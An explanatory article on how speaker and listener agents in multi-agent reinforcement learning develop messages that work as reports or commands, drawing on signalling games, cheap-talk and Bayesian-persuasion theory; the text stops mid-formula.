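# When messages become commands: how a speaker can steer a listener's policy in multi-agent reinforcement learning

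## How do learning agents come to send messages and act on them?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Many such systems include a channel over which one program can send symbols to another. The symbols have no meaning at first, and they gain one only if some ways of sending and responding to them earn more reward than others. The channel is useful when one program observes something that another needs to know to act well. It also lets the sender influence what the receiver does, which matters most when the two earn reward for different things.

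### A speaker, a listener and three landmarks

An agent is a program that repeatedly receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a reward, a number that scores the result. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, which assigns a probability to each action based on what the agent observes. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

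The usual formal setting for several agents is a partially observed Markov game. Each agent observes only part of the world's state. The agents' joint action moves the world to a new state, and each agent receives a reward. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) adds communication by giving each agent two policies, one for physical actions and one for messages. The other agents observe each message one step after it is sent.

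In a small task from *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017), a speaker and a listener share a flat world with three landmarks of different colours, one of which is the goal. The speaker alone observes the goal's colour, which is therefore its privileged information, but it cannot move. The listener can move and observes where the landmarks lie, but not which one is the goal. In the version used in *CESMA* (Lin, Debord and colleagues, 2019), the speaker's only action is to send a message with three components, the listener can go up, down, left or right or stay put, and the reward is minus the squared distance between the listener and the goal. Researchers still use the task as a test, for instance in *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025).

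The listener makes its own observation *o*, receives a message *m* and takes an action *a*. Its policy π(*a* | *o*, *m*) is a distribution over actions that may differ from one message to the next. Averaging this policy over messages gives the message-free policy, which describes how the listener acts given *o* alone.

In a simple case, the speaker's message can raise the listener's average reward from −1/3 to 0. Suppose the landmarks are at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and the reward is minus the squared distance from the listener's final position to the goal. A listener that knows the goal can stop there and get 0. One that picks a landmark at random gets 0 a third of the time and −1 otherwise, or −2/3 on average. Without the speaker, the listener does best to stop in the middle, where the squared distance to every landmark is 1/3 and the reward is always −1/3.

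### How a symbol acquires a meaning

If the agents don't have to walk, the landmark task becomes a signalling game, a model that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969 to explain how signals can get their meaning by convention. One of three goals is chosen at random, the speaker observes it and sends one of three symbols, and the listener picks a landmark. Both get a reward of 1 if the pick matches the goal and 0 otherwise. There are six ways to pair the symbols with the landmarks, and all work equally well. Which one the agents end up with is purely conventional, as Skyrms (2008) puts it in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*.

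*Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) analyses a very simple learner that can find such a code. It works as if the speaker had one urn for each goal, filled with balls that stand for symbols, and the listener had one urn for each symbol, filled with balls that stand for landmarks. Each agent draws a ball from the urn that matches what it has just observed, does what the ball indicates and puts it back. After a success, each adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn. After a failure, they change nothing.

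At the start, every urn holds one ball of each kind, and the agents succeed a third of the time. Suppose the goal is red and, by chance, the speaker draws symbol 2 and the listener draws red. Both collect a reward and add a ball of the kind they drew. Now, when the goal is red, the speaker sends symbol 2 with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3, and the listener answers symbol 2 by picking red with probability 1/2. The chance of success on a red goal rises from 1/3 to 5/12.

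On a green or blue goal the chance drops a little, to 11/36, because symbol 2 now tends to send the listener to red. This drop helps the speaker learn to use the other symbols for those goals. When the goal is green, symbol 2 succeeds only a quarter of the time and the other two symbols a third of the time, so the speaker's green urn fills faster with the other two. One chance success has therefore begun both to link symbol 2 to red and to make the speaker favor other symbols for green and blue. The success rate across all three goals has risen only from 36/108 to 37/108, but each success makes another of the same kind more likely.

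*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) measures this growth of meaning as the number of bits of information that a message carries about the state of the world. This is zero with equal urns and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, with a perfect code for three equally likely goals. Freeborn also measures the information that a message carries about the listener's act. In a perfect code the two amounts are equal, because symbol 2 goes with both the red landmark and the choice of red. The rewards of this simple game don't determine whether such a symbol works as a report or as an order.

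Learning does not always reach a perfect code. Hu and colleagues prove that the expected reward rises on average and settles, but it can settle below the maximum. Green and blue may come to share one symbol while red has two to itself, so the agents succeed two times in three. Neither agent can then do better by changing only its own habits. In Skyrms's simulations, a far from negligible share of starting points led to a partly merged code like this.

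### Two ways to train the channel

Urns are enough for three goals, but researchers use neural networks for images, positions and long sequences of moves. With neural networks, the speaker can learn from either of two sources, both described in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016).

Reinforced inter-agent learning, or RIAL, treats sending a message as one more action. The speaker's network estimates how much reward will follow each possible message, and the speaker sends the message with the highest estimate, except when it occasionally picks one at random. The training procedure then uses the reward received to correct the estimate. As in the urn model, the speaker learns only from the reward and gets no information about how the listener chose its action.

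Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) connects the speaker's network to the listener's during training. The speaker sends a real number, which the listener's network takes as input. When the listener misjudges the value of an action, DIAL calculates how a small change in the message would have changed the error, and passes this gradient back through the channel to adjust the speaker. Noise on the channel pushes the numbers towards two well-separated clusters, so after training the speaker can send a 0 or 1 instead.

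The DIAL gradient helps most at the start, before the agents share a code. Foerster and colleagues show why with a game in which the speaker observes one random bit, the listener observes another, and the reward is +1 or −1 depending on both bits and the listener's action. Until the listener responds to messages in some regular way, +1 and −1 follow every message equally often. Every message then has an estimated value of zero, and the average correction to a RIAL speaker is also zero. The DIAL gradient varies with what the listener observed and did, so its contributions do not cancel out.

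The experiments fit this account. In one, agents played prisoners who visit a room one at a time and can communicate only through a light switch. The game ends when one of them announces that everyone has visited. With three prisoners, both RIAL and DIAL found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes. With four, RIAL agents that each trained their own network did no better than agents that could not communicate. In another task, where agents had to convey a handwritten digit one bit at a time, RIAL failed and DIAL reached the optimum.

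Both algorithms are a decade old, but the division between them has lasted. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) sorts later systems into those that pass gradients between agents and those that learn messages by reinforcement. Eccles and colleagues object that a differentiable channel in effect turns several agents into one. Training adjusts a DIAL speaker to reduce the listener's error, which leaves little room for a goal of its own. Most questions about steering therefore concern speakers trained like RIAL's, to raise their own reward.

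The landmark task was hard to learn from reward alone. Lowe and colleagues tried several standard algorithms, and all of them failed in the same way. The speaker repeated one symbol whatever the goal, and the listener walked to the middle of the landmarks. They attribute this to the speaker losing reward for a correct symbol when the listener walks the wrong way. To fix this, they gave each agent a critic (a network that estimates future reward) that was used only during training and took both agents' observations and actions as input. The listener then reached the goal 84% of the time.

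### Cheap talk and babbling

Messages in all these systems are what economists call cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Sending a symbol changes rewards only through what the listener does next.

Agents can therefore always end up silent, or sending messages that carry no information. If the speaker sends symbols without regard to the goal, the listener gains nothing by attending to them and does best by walking to the middle. If the listener walks to the middle whatever it receives, the speaker gains nothing by choosing its symbols carefully. Neither can improve by changing alone. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and Sobel (2007) notes in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk* that one always exists, typically alongside others in which messages do carry information.

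Learning agents sometimes drift out of babbling, since an agent that departs from it loses nothing. In the bare three-goal game with equal odds, Skyrms finds that complete babbling is unstable because small chance correlations between symbols and goals grow, as in the urns. With unequal odds, babbling can persist. If the goal is red 60% of the time, and some symbol raises the chance of green from 20% to 25%, the listener should still go to red. Such a faint signal doesn't change the best action, so it brings no extra reward that would strengthen it. Eccles and colleagues make the same point about any task with a single best way to act without messages. They add that the randomness designers build in to make agents explore also keeps the speaker's messages close to noise.

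Eccles and colleagues trained a speaker and a listener that each saw a different handwritten digit, and the listener had to name the sum. In 50 runs without a training bonus, the agents never learned to use the channel. When the speaker got a bonus for sending different messages in different situations, 49 of 50 runs succeeded. When the listener got a bonus for acting differently on different messages, 44 succeeded, and with both bonuses all 50 did. The listener's bonus is odd because it encourages the agent to act on messages before they mean anything.

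### Shared, partly conflicting and opposed rewards

So far, the speaker and listener have earned the same reward, so the speaker has had no reason to mislead. Their rewards can also conflict, partly or completely. With partly conflicting rewards, the speaker in the landmark task might earn a reward when the listener reaches the goal and an additional reward when it ends up near the blue landmark. With opposed rewards, the speaker earns exactly what the listener loses.

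When the speaker's and listener's rewards are opposed, the speaker can only babble, sending messages that convey no information. If the listener went wherever some symbol pointed, the speaker would use that symbol to send it to the wrong place, and the listener would do better to stop responding. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of teaching slides on cheap talk, lists such zero-sum games among those in which no equilibrium conveys information. It also lists games in which the speaker gains from one particular action whatever the state, even though the rewards are not directly opposed. If the speaker earns reward only when the listener walks to blue, it will always send whichever symbol means blue, and the symbol will soon mean nothing. Some alignment between their preferences makes informative messages possible, though not certain.

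Most of the interesting cases lie between full cooperation and full conflict. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject two simple views economists have held, that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and that talk is never credible because it is cheap. Zhu and colleagues describe experiments in which opponents that could communicate with the learning agents eventually stopped doing so, to avoid exploitation. Eccles and colleagues, who studied only fully cooperative tasks, warn that in other tasks a habit of listening can harm an agent by letting others exploit it through the channel.

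That exposure exists even when speaker and listener cooperate perfectly, as a test by Eccles and colleagues shows. In their Treasure Hunt game, one agent can find treasure but cannot reach it, and its partner can reach the treasure but has trouble finding it. After training, the experimenters replaced the finder's messages with one constant symbol, the one most strongly associated with a particular tunnel, regardless of where the treasure was. In a typical trained pair, the partner then reached that tunnel after about 36 steps on average, compared with about 101 when it received the finder's own messages.

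For a given observation *o*, the listener's policy π(*a* | *o*, *m*) has one distribution over actions for each message *m*, and whoever chooses the message chooses among these distributions. In a babbling equilibrium the distributions are identical, so the choice of message has no effect on the listener's actions. As the listener learns to use the channel, the distributions become more different and the sender's choice has more effect. In the triangle of landmarks, a listener that has learned the code perfectly scores 0 with a faithful speaker and −1 with one that names the wrong landmark, while a listener that never learned it scores −1/3 with either.

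## What makes a message a command, and why does training produce commands?

Every useful message changes what the listener does, but not every useful message is a command. A weather forecast affects what people wear, but it is an informative message (philosophers say indicative) because it identifies a state of the world and leaves the choice of action to the listener. A drill sergeant's shout is a command (philosophers say imperative) because it identifies an action without identifying the state of the world. Trained agents send symbols that have no grammar, so any difference between informing and commanding has to lie in how the speaker and listener use them.

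### One lantern, two readings

One of Lewis's examples of a signalling game in *Convention* (1969) is a lantern code from the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church was to hang one lantern if the British army came by land and two if it came by sea, and Paul Revere was to prepare the defence accordingly. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, describe the model as two rules linked by the sign. The sexton's rule maps states to signs, and Revere's maps signs to acts.

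One lantern could mean "the British are coming by land" or "prepare for an attack by land". Like symbol 2 in the landmark game, it identifies both the state and the act, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer either reading.

Planer and Godfrey-Smith think it is a mistake to search for the one feature of a sign that is its meaning. In their view, nothing is left to explain once someone has described the speaker's rule for choosing messages, the listener's rule for responding to them, what these rules achieve and why they exist. This view suits research on trained agents, because an experimenter can feed the speaker's network every state and the listener's network every message and write both rules down. The remaining task is to find which facts about the rules distinguish a report from a command.

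### Who works out what to do

Lewis himself classified signals by who has to deliberate. If the listener has to work out what to do, the signal is a "signal-that", or indicative. If the speaker has to work it out and the listener only has to act, it is a "signal-to", or imperative. If both descriptions fit, it is neutral.

Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, turned this idea into a model. In it, deliberation means any mechanism that turns information into an output such as a decision, so even a cell can deliberate. What matters is which of the two agents acquires and processes the information. For a pair of neural networks, that means which network computes the move.

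Animal alarm calls show why the division of labour might matter. Vervet monkeys that hear the call for a snake stand up and look around before deciding what to do, but they run up a tree at once when they hear the call for a leopard. California ground squirrels have one call mostly for hawks and another for predators on the ground, but they sometimes use the hawk call for a ground predator that is already close and the ground call for a distant hawk. Huttegger suggests that the calls may indicate urgency rather than the kind of predator, with one meaning roughly "run" and the other "there is something out there".

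The model has two states, two signals and two acts, and each agent also chooses whether to deliberate. In one state the speaker must deliberate and the listener must not, as when a hawk is overhead. In the other state the roles are reversed. Both agents get a reward of 1 if the act and both choices about deliberation are right, and 0 otherwise. Of the 54 equilibria in which neither agent randomises, only two are strict, meaning that either agent would do worse by changing strategy alone. In both, one signal works as a command and the other as a report. Huttegger simulated populations in which the more successful strategies spread, and every population reached one of these two equilibria.

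A softer version gives half the reward when the agents choose the right act but swap roles. About 80% of simulated populations still reached one of the two mixed codes. About 5% reached each of four other codes, and in two of those four the speaker always deliberates and the listener never does. So roughly 10% of populations ended up with only commands, although the payoffs favoured a command in only one of the two states.

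If the payoff is the same whoever deliberates, Huttegger's model reduces to the simple signalling game, and the distinction loses its meaning. The distinction therefore requires a lower payoff when the wrong agent deliberates. This is easy to imagine in trained agents, since a listener with a small network, or one that must move before it could search for a route, benefits if the speaker has already deliberated.

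### Information about the state, information about the act

*Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) reviews the objections to this model. One comes from Kevin Zollman, who argued in 2011 that an indicative should carry perfect information about the state but not the act, and an imperative about the act but not the state. But in Huttegger's equilibria, every signal carries perfect information about both.

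Zollman's remedy was to add a second listener. Suppose two delivery robots reach a fork where one must go left and the other right, and both assignments are equally likely. A speaker sees which robot should take which road and can send each robot its own symbol. All three get a reward if both robots take the correct roads, and two quite different codes achieve this every time.

In the assertive code, the speaker sends both robots the same symbol, X if robot 1 should go left and Y if robot 2 should go left. When the symbol is X, robot 1 goes left and robot 2 goes right. X identifies the arrangement, so it carries 1 bit about the state. Someone who sees a robot receive X but doesn't know which robot it is has an even chance of guessing where it will go, so X carries 0 bits about the act.

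In the directive code, both robots go left when they receive X and right when they receive Y, and the speaker sends X to whichever robot should go left. X now carries 1 bit of information about the act. It carries 0 bits about the state, because the speaker sends one X and one Y in either arrangement.

Both codes earn the full reward, so a shared goal doesn't favour the assertive one. A common shortcut in multi-agent training is to run the same network in every robot. If that network doesn't also receive the robot's number, the same symbol leads both robots to do the same thing, and only the directive code can make them act differently.

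Zollman's separation depends on averaging over the two robots. An observer who knows that robot 1 received X can infer the arrangement, and so can robot 1 if it knows its own number. So a command can still reveal the state to a listener that knows enough about the situation.

In economics, *Language Barriers* (Blume and Board, 2009) makes the same distinction, calling the set of states that a message indicates its indicative meaning and the action that it induces its imperative meaning. The paper shows that uncertainty about how well the other party knows the language makes these meanings diverge, because a message can then fail to produce the usual action.

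The two meanings also depend on different agents. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) represents a signal's information about the world as the list of each state's probability given the signal. That list depends only on how common the states are and on the speaker's rule, so it would stay the same even if the listener answered every signal with the worst possible act. Information about the act also depends on the listener's rule. A speaker can therefore send reports that no listener acts on, but a symbol becomes a command only when some listener has learned to act on it.

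The linguist Michael Franke objects to using deliberation to distinguish directives from assertions. As Chen summarizes the objection, field linguists don't identify imperatives by checking whether anyone deliberated before speaking. *On Assertoric and Directive Signals and the Evolution of Dynamic Meaning* (Franke, 2012) argues that formal models should instead use the criteria by which linguists tell clause types apart across languages. Franke adds that a model of giving a directive needs norms that evolve together with the meanings.

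Chen replies that the first point has less force for animal signals, which were part of what Huttegger wanted to explain. It also has less force for the symbols of trained agents, which have no clause types. Franke's second point is harder to dismiss. A human order can create an obligation, and someone who ignores it has still received an order. The landmark listener has only a policy, so a symbol is no longer a command if the listener stops acting on it.

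### When the listener also sees something

If a single listener observes only the message and doesn't act at random, every message determines its action. A message can be a report that leaves the choice open only if the listener has another source of information, as in Chen's game.

The state has three parts, *a*, *b* and *c*, each with two equally likely values. The speaker observes *a* and *b*, the listener observes *c*, and there are two possible acts. A message has two components, each with two possible values, so there are four possible messages. The right act depends on the state as follows.

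| The speaker observes | Right act if the listener observes c1 | Right act if the listener observes c2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 and b1 | act 1 | act 1 |
| a1 and b2 | act 2 | act 2 |
| a2 and b1 | act 1 | act 2 |
| a2 and b2 | act 2 | act 1 |

The speaker needs a different message for each row to be right every time. The listener can act on a message for either of the first two rows without looking at *c*. A message for either of the last two leaves both acts equally likely, so the listener must also look at *c*. Chen calls the first kind of message imperative and the second kind indicative.

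There are 24 ways to pair the four messages with the four rows. In eight of them, each component of the message tracks one part of the state. One component tracks *a* and so marks mood, much as the missing subject marks "close the door" as an order. The other tracks *b*, the content shared by the order and the report. Chen simulated the game with the same simple reinforcement learning as in the urn model, and about a third of the runs that reached a perfect code reached one of these eight. Chance would give the same fraction, so the game makes marking possible but does not favour it.

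A critic could still read all four messages as reports, because the component that works as a marker reports *a*. Chen accepts this reading as legitimate and claims only that the other is plausible too. Any command can be read as a report in this way. For example, "go to red" can be read as "the state is one of those in which going to red is best".

Chen's table nevertheless suggests a test that doesn't depend on names. With the message *m* held fixed, the listener's policy π(*a* | *o*, *m*) is a rule that maps its own observation *o* to an act *a*, so each message selects a rule. The message works as a command when the rule gives the same act for every observation, and works more as a report the more the act varies with the observation. An experimenter can check this by holding the message constant and changing what the listener sees.

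### Why a shared goal does not rule out commands

Consider what each agent learns in a game where the listener observes only the message. Write *r*(*s*, *a*) for the reward when the listener takes action *a* in state *s*. For a speaker in state *s*, the expected reward of sending message *m* is

Σₐ π(*a* | *m*) *r*(*s*, *a*),

the sum over actions of the chance that *m* produces the action, times the reward for that action. For a listener that has received *m*, the expected reward of taking action *a* is

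Σₛ P(*s* | *m*) *r*(*s*, *a*),

where P(*s* | *m*) is the probability of the state given the message. The listener learns to treat messages as evidence about the state. The speaker learns which message brings about which action. Two messages that produce the same actions are worth exactly the same to it, however much they differ as descriptions.

Suppose each of the three landmarks may hide either gold or silver, with equal rewards for both. There are now six states, and identifying one takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The listener still has only three choices, so log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, is enough to get the full reward. Once the speaker has learned a symbol that brings the listener to red, it gains nothing from developing a second one to distinguish gold at red from silver at red. If it uses one symbol for both, that symbol identifies the action but not the state.

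In any single decision where the speaker observes everything that affects the reward, it can work out the best action, and a listener told only that action does as well as one that sees the whole state. With n available actions, the message needs at most log₂(n) bits, however large the state is, so one bit is enough for two actions. In a related result, economists proved that a speaker who commits to a signalling scheme in advance loses nothing by only recommending actions, even when its interests differ from the listener's.

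So commands are sufficient under these conditions, but whether agents settle on them depends on how much information the channel can carry, how long the task lasts and what the listener can see for itself.

### Counting bits on a grid

Suppose a listener starts in the middle of a 5-by-5 grid. The goal is equally likely to be in any of the other 24 cells, and the task ends when the listener reaches it. The listener sees its own position but not the goal, while the speaker sees both.

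Naming the goal takes log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, and the speaker needs to do it only once if the listener can remember the message. Naming one of the four moves (up, down, left or right) takes 2 bits, but the speaker has to do it at every step. Of the 24 cells, four are one step away, eight are two steps away, eight are three, and the four corners are four. Naming moves therefore takes fewer bits than naming the goal for the 12 nearest cells (2 or 4) and more for the other 12 (6 or 8). The average distance is 2.5 steps, so naming moves takes 5 bits on average, slightly more than naming the goal.

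The gap widens quickly on larger grids. From the middle of a grid with *n* cells on each side (*n* odd), the goal is *n*/2 steps away on average, so communicating the moves takes an average of *n* bits, while naming the goal takes log₂(*n*² − 1) bits.

| Grid | Naming the goal once | Naming every move, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 3.0 bits | 3 bits |
| 5 by 5 | 4.6 bits | 5 bits |
| 9 by 9 | 6.3 bits | 9 bits |
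| 21 by 21 | 8.8 bits | 21 bits |

The comparison reverses if the listener has no memory. The speaker would then have to send the goal again at every step, which takes 4.6 bits each time on the small grid, while a move takes 2. Commands therefore use fewer bits at every step and at every distance, and their advantage grows with the size of the grid. Commands also have the advantage when the limit applies to each message rather than to the total, because a 2-bit message can specify any move but cannot identify one goal among 24.

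Another code uses fewer bits than either of these. If the listener stops when it reaches the goal, the speaker can tell it which route to walk instead of where the goal is. Eight well-chosen routes from the middle are enough to reach all 24 cells by a shortest path. Fewer won't do, because eight cells lie three steps away and a shortest path passes through only one of them. The speaker therefore sends a single 3-bit message, which commands a whole sequence of moves but leaves the listener uncertain about which cell on the route holds the goal.

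Whether a message counts as a command also depends on what counts as an action. If the actions are individual moves, "The goal is in the top left corner" is a report, because the listener still chooses every move. If the listener only chooses where to go, the same message has the same effect as "go to the top left corner".

All these savings assume that the speaker sees everything relevant. Suppose the goal is one cell up and one cell to the right of the listener. With probability *q*, a wall that only the listener can see blocks the cell on the right. A listener that knows the goal goes up first when it sees the wall, and still arrives in two moves. A listener that only obeys gets the command "right" and pushes against the wall. Unless the speaker changes its command when the listener fails to move, the listener arrives with probability 1 − *q* instead of 1.

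The speaker could send a conditional command, such as "right, or up if right is blocked". But conditional commands get longer as the listener sees more. Each of the four neighbouring cells may be open or blocked, which makes 16 patterns, and a rule that assigns one of four moves to each pattern takes up to 32 bits to specify. Naming the goal takes 4.6 bits, and a listener that can plan works out the moves itself. A report also stays useful when the listener's task changes. An agent that has learned to recognise where the goal is could use the same message to avoid it, whereas a list of moves towards the goal would be little help.

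### What trained agents send

Kajić, Aygün and Precup (2020), in *Learning to cooperate*, trained agents on grids of this size with five arrangements of walls. The speaker saw the goal but not the listener, and sent one symbol at the start, which the listener could see throughout the episode. The listener saw its own position and always started in the middle, so a single symbol could stand for a whole route. Both got a reward of 1 if the listener reached the goal before the episode ended at random, so shorter routes were more likely to earn the reward.

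With only three or four symbols, each symbol came to cover a region, such as one room or everything to the left of the middle. In one of the layouts without inner walls, the listener responded to each of four symbols by searching the region cell by cell until it reached the goal. Performance rose with every added symbol up to about eight and then levelled off, except in a layout of corridors, where it peaked at about four. Kajić and colleagues point out that these numbers roughly match the smallest number of shortest paths needed to reach every goal, which is eight in most layouts and four in the corridors.

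When the vocabulary had nine symbols, most of them stood for all the goals along one shortest path, as in the 3-bit code. Such a symbol is a command because it fixes the listener's entire walk without identifying the goal. Other symbols stood for a single cell and fit both readings, like Revere's lantern. As the vocabulary grew further, speakers tended to give each location its own symbol, although this did not increase the reward.

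*Entropy Minimization in Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2020) found a stronger tendency to economise. In one game, the speaker saw eight random bits, and the listener saw some of them and had to output all eight. The messages carried little more than the bits the listener lacked, even though the channel had room for all eight. In another game, the speaker saw an image and the listener had to name its class. The messages carried less information about the image when there were fewer classes. The second result is the closer parallel to commands, because the speaker dropped details that made no difference to the listener's answer.

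The two studies agree about low-capacity channels but differ about high-capacity ones, which may partly reflect how their speakers were designed. The speaker in the grid experiments learned the value of each symbol separately for each goal, so once there were enough symbols, nothing pushed it to use the same symbol for two goals on the same route. Kharitonov and colleagues found that the pressure to economise grew as they made the channel more discrete. Neither study supports the general claim that training always produces the smallest possible code.

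Messages look more like reports when the listener can see a good deal for itself. Patel, Wani and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, placed a navigator with a camera in realistic models of houses to find a series of coloured objects. The speaker had a map of the objects and the navigator's position and heading, but it had to find out from the navigator's messages which object came next. With three objects to find, the navigator found 26% of them without a partner and 70% with the better of two kinds of channel, the same share as a single agent that had the map itself.

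Most of the speaker's messages on that channel fell into three groups, sent mainly when the object was behind the navigator, close in front of it or further ahead. The navigator moved forward 44% of the time after the first kind, 52% after the second and 63% after the third. The messages changed how often it took each action but didn't determine its next one. When the object was in view, the experimenters could replace the speaker's messages with random ones without changing the navigator's overall performance. In the terms of Chen's game, the navigator's own observation determined its action at those moments. Even so, Patel and colleagues interpret the messages both as "goal is behind you" and as "look behind", so it remains unclear whether they are descriptions or commands.

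A listener that already has the speaker's information needs neither reports nor commands. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) simulated pairs of small wheeled robots that had to find a patch of food they could detect only by driving over it. Each robot could switch a signal on or off, and its partner could sense the direction the signal came from. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful controllers, selected pairs only for time spent on the food.

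When the robots also had a compass that pointed to the food, signalling fell to zero by generation 90 of 150. Without the compass, two of three runs produced signals that the partner used. In one of these runs, a robot signalled during 96% of its time on the food and 1% of its time elsewhere. An observer could translate this signal as "food here" or "come here". Switching the signal off in tests reduced the robots' share of time on the food from 59% to 46%. Giving it a random direction instead reduced the share to 35%, so a robot that had learned to follow the signal did worse with a misleading signal than with none.

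The compass result comes from a single run that used a genetic algorithm, not reinforcement learning, but it fits the formulas above. If the listener already knows the best action, no message can improve on it, and reward stops supporting the code. Needing information doesn't guarantee that agents will communicate, since one of the runs never developed a signal. That run scored as well as the other two in the small arena. In a larger arena, agents spent 55% of their time on the food in a run with a food signal and 39% in a run without any signal.

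Evidence from human players is still limited. *Indicative versus Imperative Meaning in Cheap-Talk Games* (Sémirat, 2024) describes an experiment with 386 participants that tests whether messages become tied to states or to actions, with and without a conflict of interest. The first results suggest that coordination and conflict affect which meaning players adopt.

### Commands by design

In some systems, the designer builds commands in instead of leaving them to emerge from training. Action advising is the clearest example. In *Teaching on a Budget* (2013), Torrey and Taylor let a trained agent watch a beginner and tell it, a limited number of times, which action to take. The beginner takes the advised action and learns from the outcome. Because the advice names an action, the two agents can represent the world quite differently as long as they share the same set of actions. Since advice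 is limited, the teacher does well to save it for states where it estimates that the best action is far better than the worst.

Manager-worker hierarchies use commands at a higher level. In Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), a manager sets a task for the agent below it and rewards that agent for completing it, even if this doesn't serve the manager's own goal, which the worker doesn't need to know. Ahilan and Dayan applied the idea to several agents in *Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their manager learned from the environment's reward and sent subgoals to workers, which were rewarded for reaching them. With a suitable set of subgoals to choose from, this worked better than giving all the agents one shared reward, especially as the number of agents grew.

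The manager alone chooses the subgoal, and the worker chooses the individual moves to reach it, so the worker can steer around an obstacle that the manager doesn't see. The worker has no incentive to refuse a harmful subgoal, because the designer rewards it for reaching whatever subgoal it receives.

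## How far can a speaker steer a listener that has its own goals?

A listener with its own goals, unlike a feudal worker, has no built-in reason to obey, so it follows a message only if it expects to gain by doing so. Economists have worked out how far a speaker can steer a rational listener, meaning one that draws correct conclusions from each message and then takes the action with the highest expected reward. The answer depends heavily on whether the speaker can commit in advance to a rule for choosing messages.

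### Talk without commitment

Suppose the goal is equally likely to be anywhere on a line from 0 to 1, and only the speaker sees it. The listener walks to a point and loses the squared distance between that point and the goal. The speaker wants the listener to stop a small distance *b* to the right of the goal, and loses the squared distance between where the listener stops and that preferred point.

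An exact code can't last in this game. If the listener went to whatever position the speaker named, the speaker would name a point *b* too far to the right. If the listener learned to subtract *b*, the speaker would add 2*b*, and so on.

A vague code can be stable. Suppose the speaker sends "left" when the goal is below some boundary *x*, and "right" otherwise. The listener does best to stop in the middle of the indicated interval, at *x*/2 for "left" or (1 + *x*)/2 for "right". The speaker has no reason to send the wrong word if, when the goal is exactly on the boundary, the speaker's preferred point *x* + *b* is equally far from both stops. This gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*. When *b* is 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3 and the listener stops at 0.15 or 0.65. If the goal is at 0.3, the speaker wants the listener to stop at 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either stop.

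Codes with more words must meet the same condition at every boundary, so each interval is 4*b* longer than the one to its left. Only a limited number of intervals fit on the line, and that number falls as *b* grows.

| Gap *b* between the two preferred points | Most intervals possible | Listener's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (babbling) | 0.083 |

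Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that this pattern is general. Under standard assumptions, every equilibrium works as if the speaker reported only which interval the state lies in. Under further assumptions, the listener's expected reward in the equilibrium with the most intervals rises as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

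The speaker on the line can steer the listener very little. A rational listener stops at the average of the goals that fit the message, so its average stop over many rounds is 1/2 under any code, and the speaker can't shift that average to the right. The conflict also hurts the speaker, whose average loss is the listener's average loss plus *b*², or 0.041 when *b* is 0.1. If the listener always knew the goal exactly, the speaker would lose only 0.01, so it would gain from being able to make a binding promise of honesty.

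### A speaker that binds itself

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, studied a speaker that can commit to any signalling scheme. The speaker chooses the scheme before the state is known, the listener observes the choice, and the speaker then sends messages as the scheme prescribes. Because the scheme settles what each message means, the two can't get stuck in babbling. On the line, the speaker would commit to naming the goal exactly, which is also best for the listener.

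In other games the speaker commits to something less honest. Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts, when 30% of defendants are guilty. Without evidence the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, and must report the result truthfully. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

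### Why recommendations are enough

Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a committed speaker loses nothing by only recommending actions, so it needn't search through every possible vocabulary for its best scheme. Their argument is close to the revelation principle in economics.

Any scheme can be rewritten by replacing each message with the name of the action the listener takes after it, so that messages leading to the same action merge into one. For example, an employer might hire after an "outstanding" letter, which means the candidate is strong with probability 90%, and also after a "good" letter, which means 60%. If both letters instead read "hire", the probability that the candidate is strong is between 60% and 90%, so hiring is still the better choice.

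The same reasoning works in general. If the speaker merges all messages that led the listener to the same action into one recommendation, that action's expected advantage over any alternative is a weighted average of its advantages under the original messages. None of those was negative, because the listener chose the action after each message, so the average is not negative either. The listener therefore follows the recommendation and takes the same actions in the same states as before, and both agents receive the same rewards.

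A speaker can't recommend just anything, however. Let *P*(*s*) be the prior probability of state *s*, φ(*a* | *s*) the probability that the speaker recommends action *a* in that state, and *r*(*s*, *a*) the listener's reward. The listener follows the recommendations if

Σₛ *P*(*s*) φ(*a* | *s*) [*r*(*s*, *a*) − *r*(*s*, *a*′)] ≥ 0

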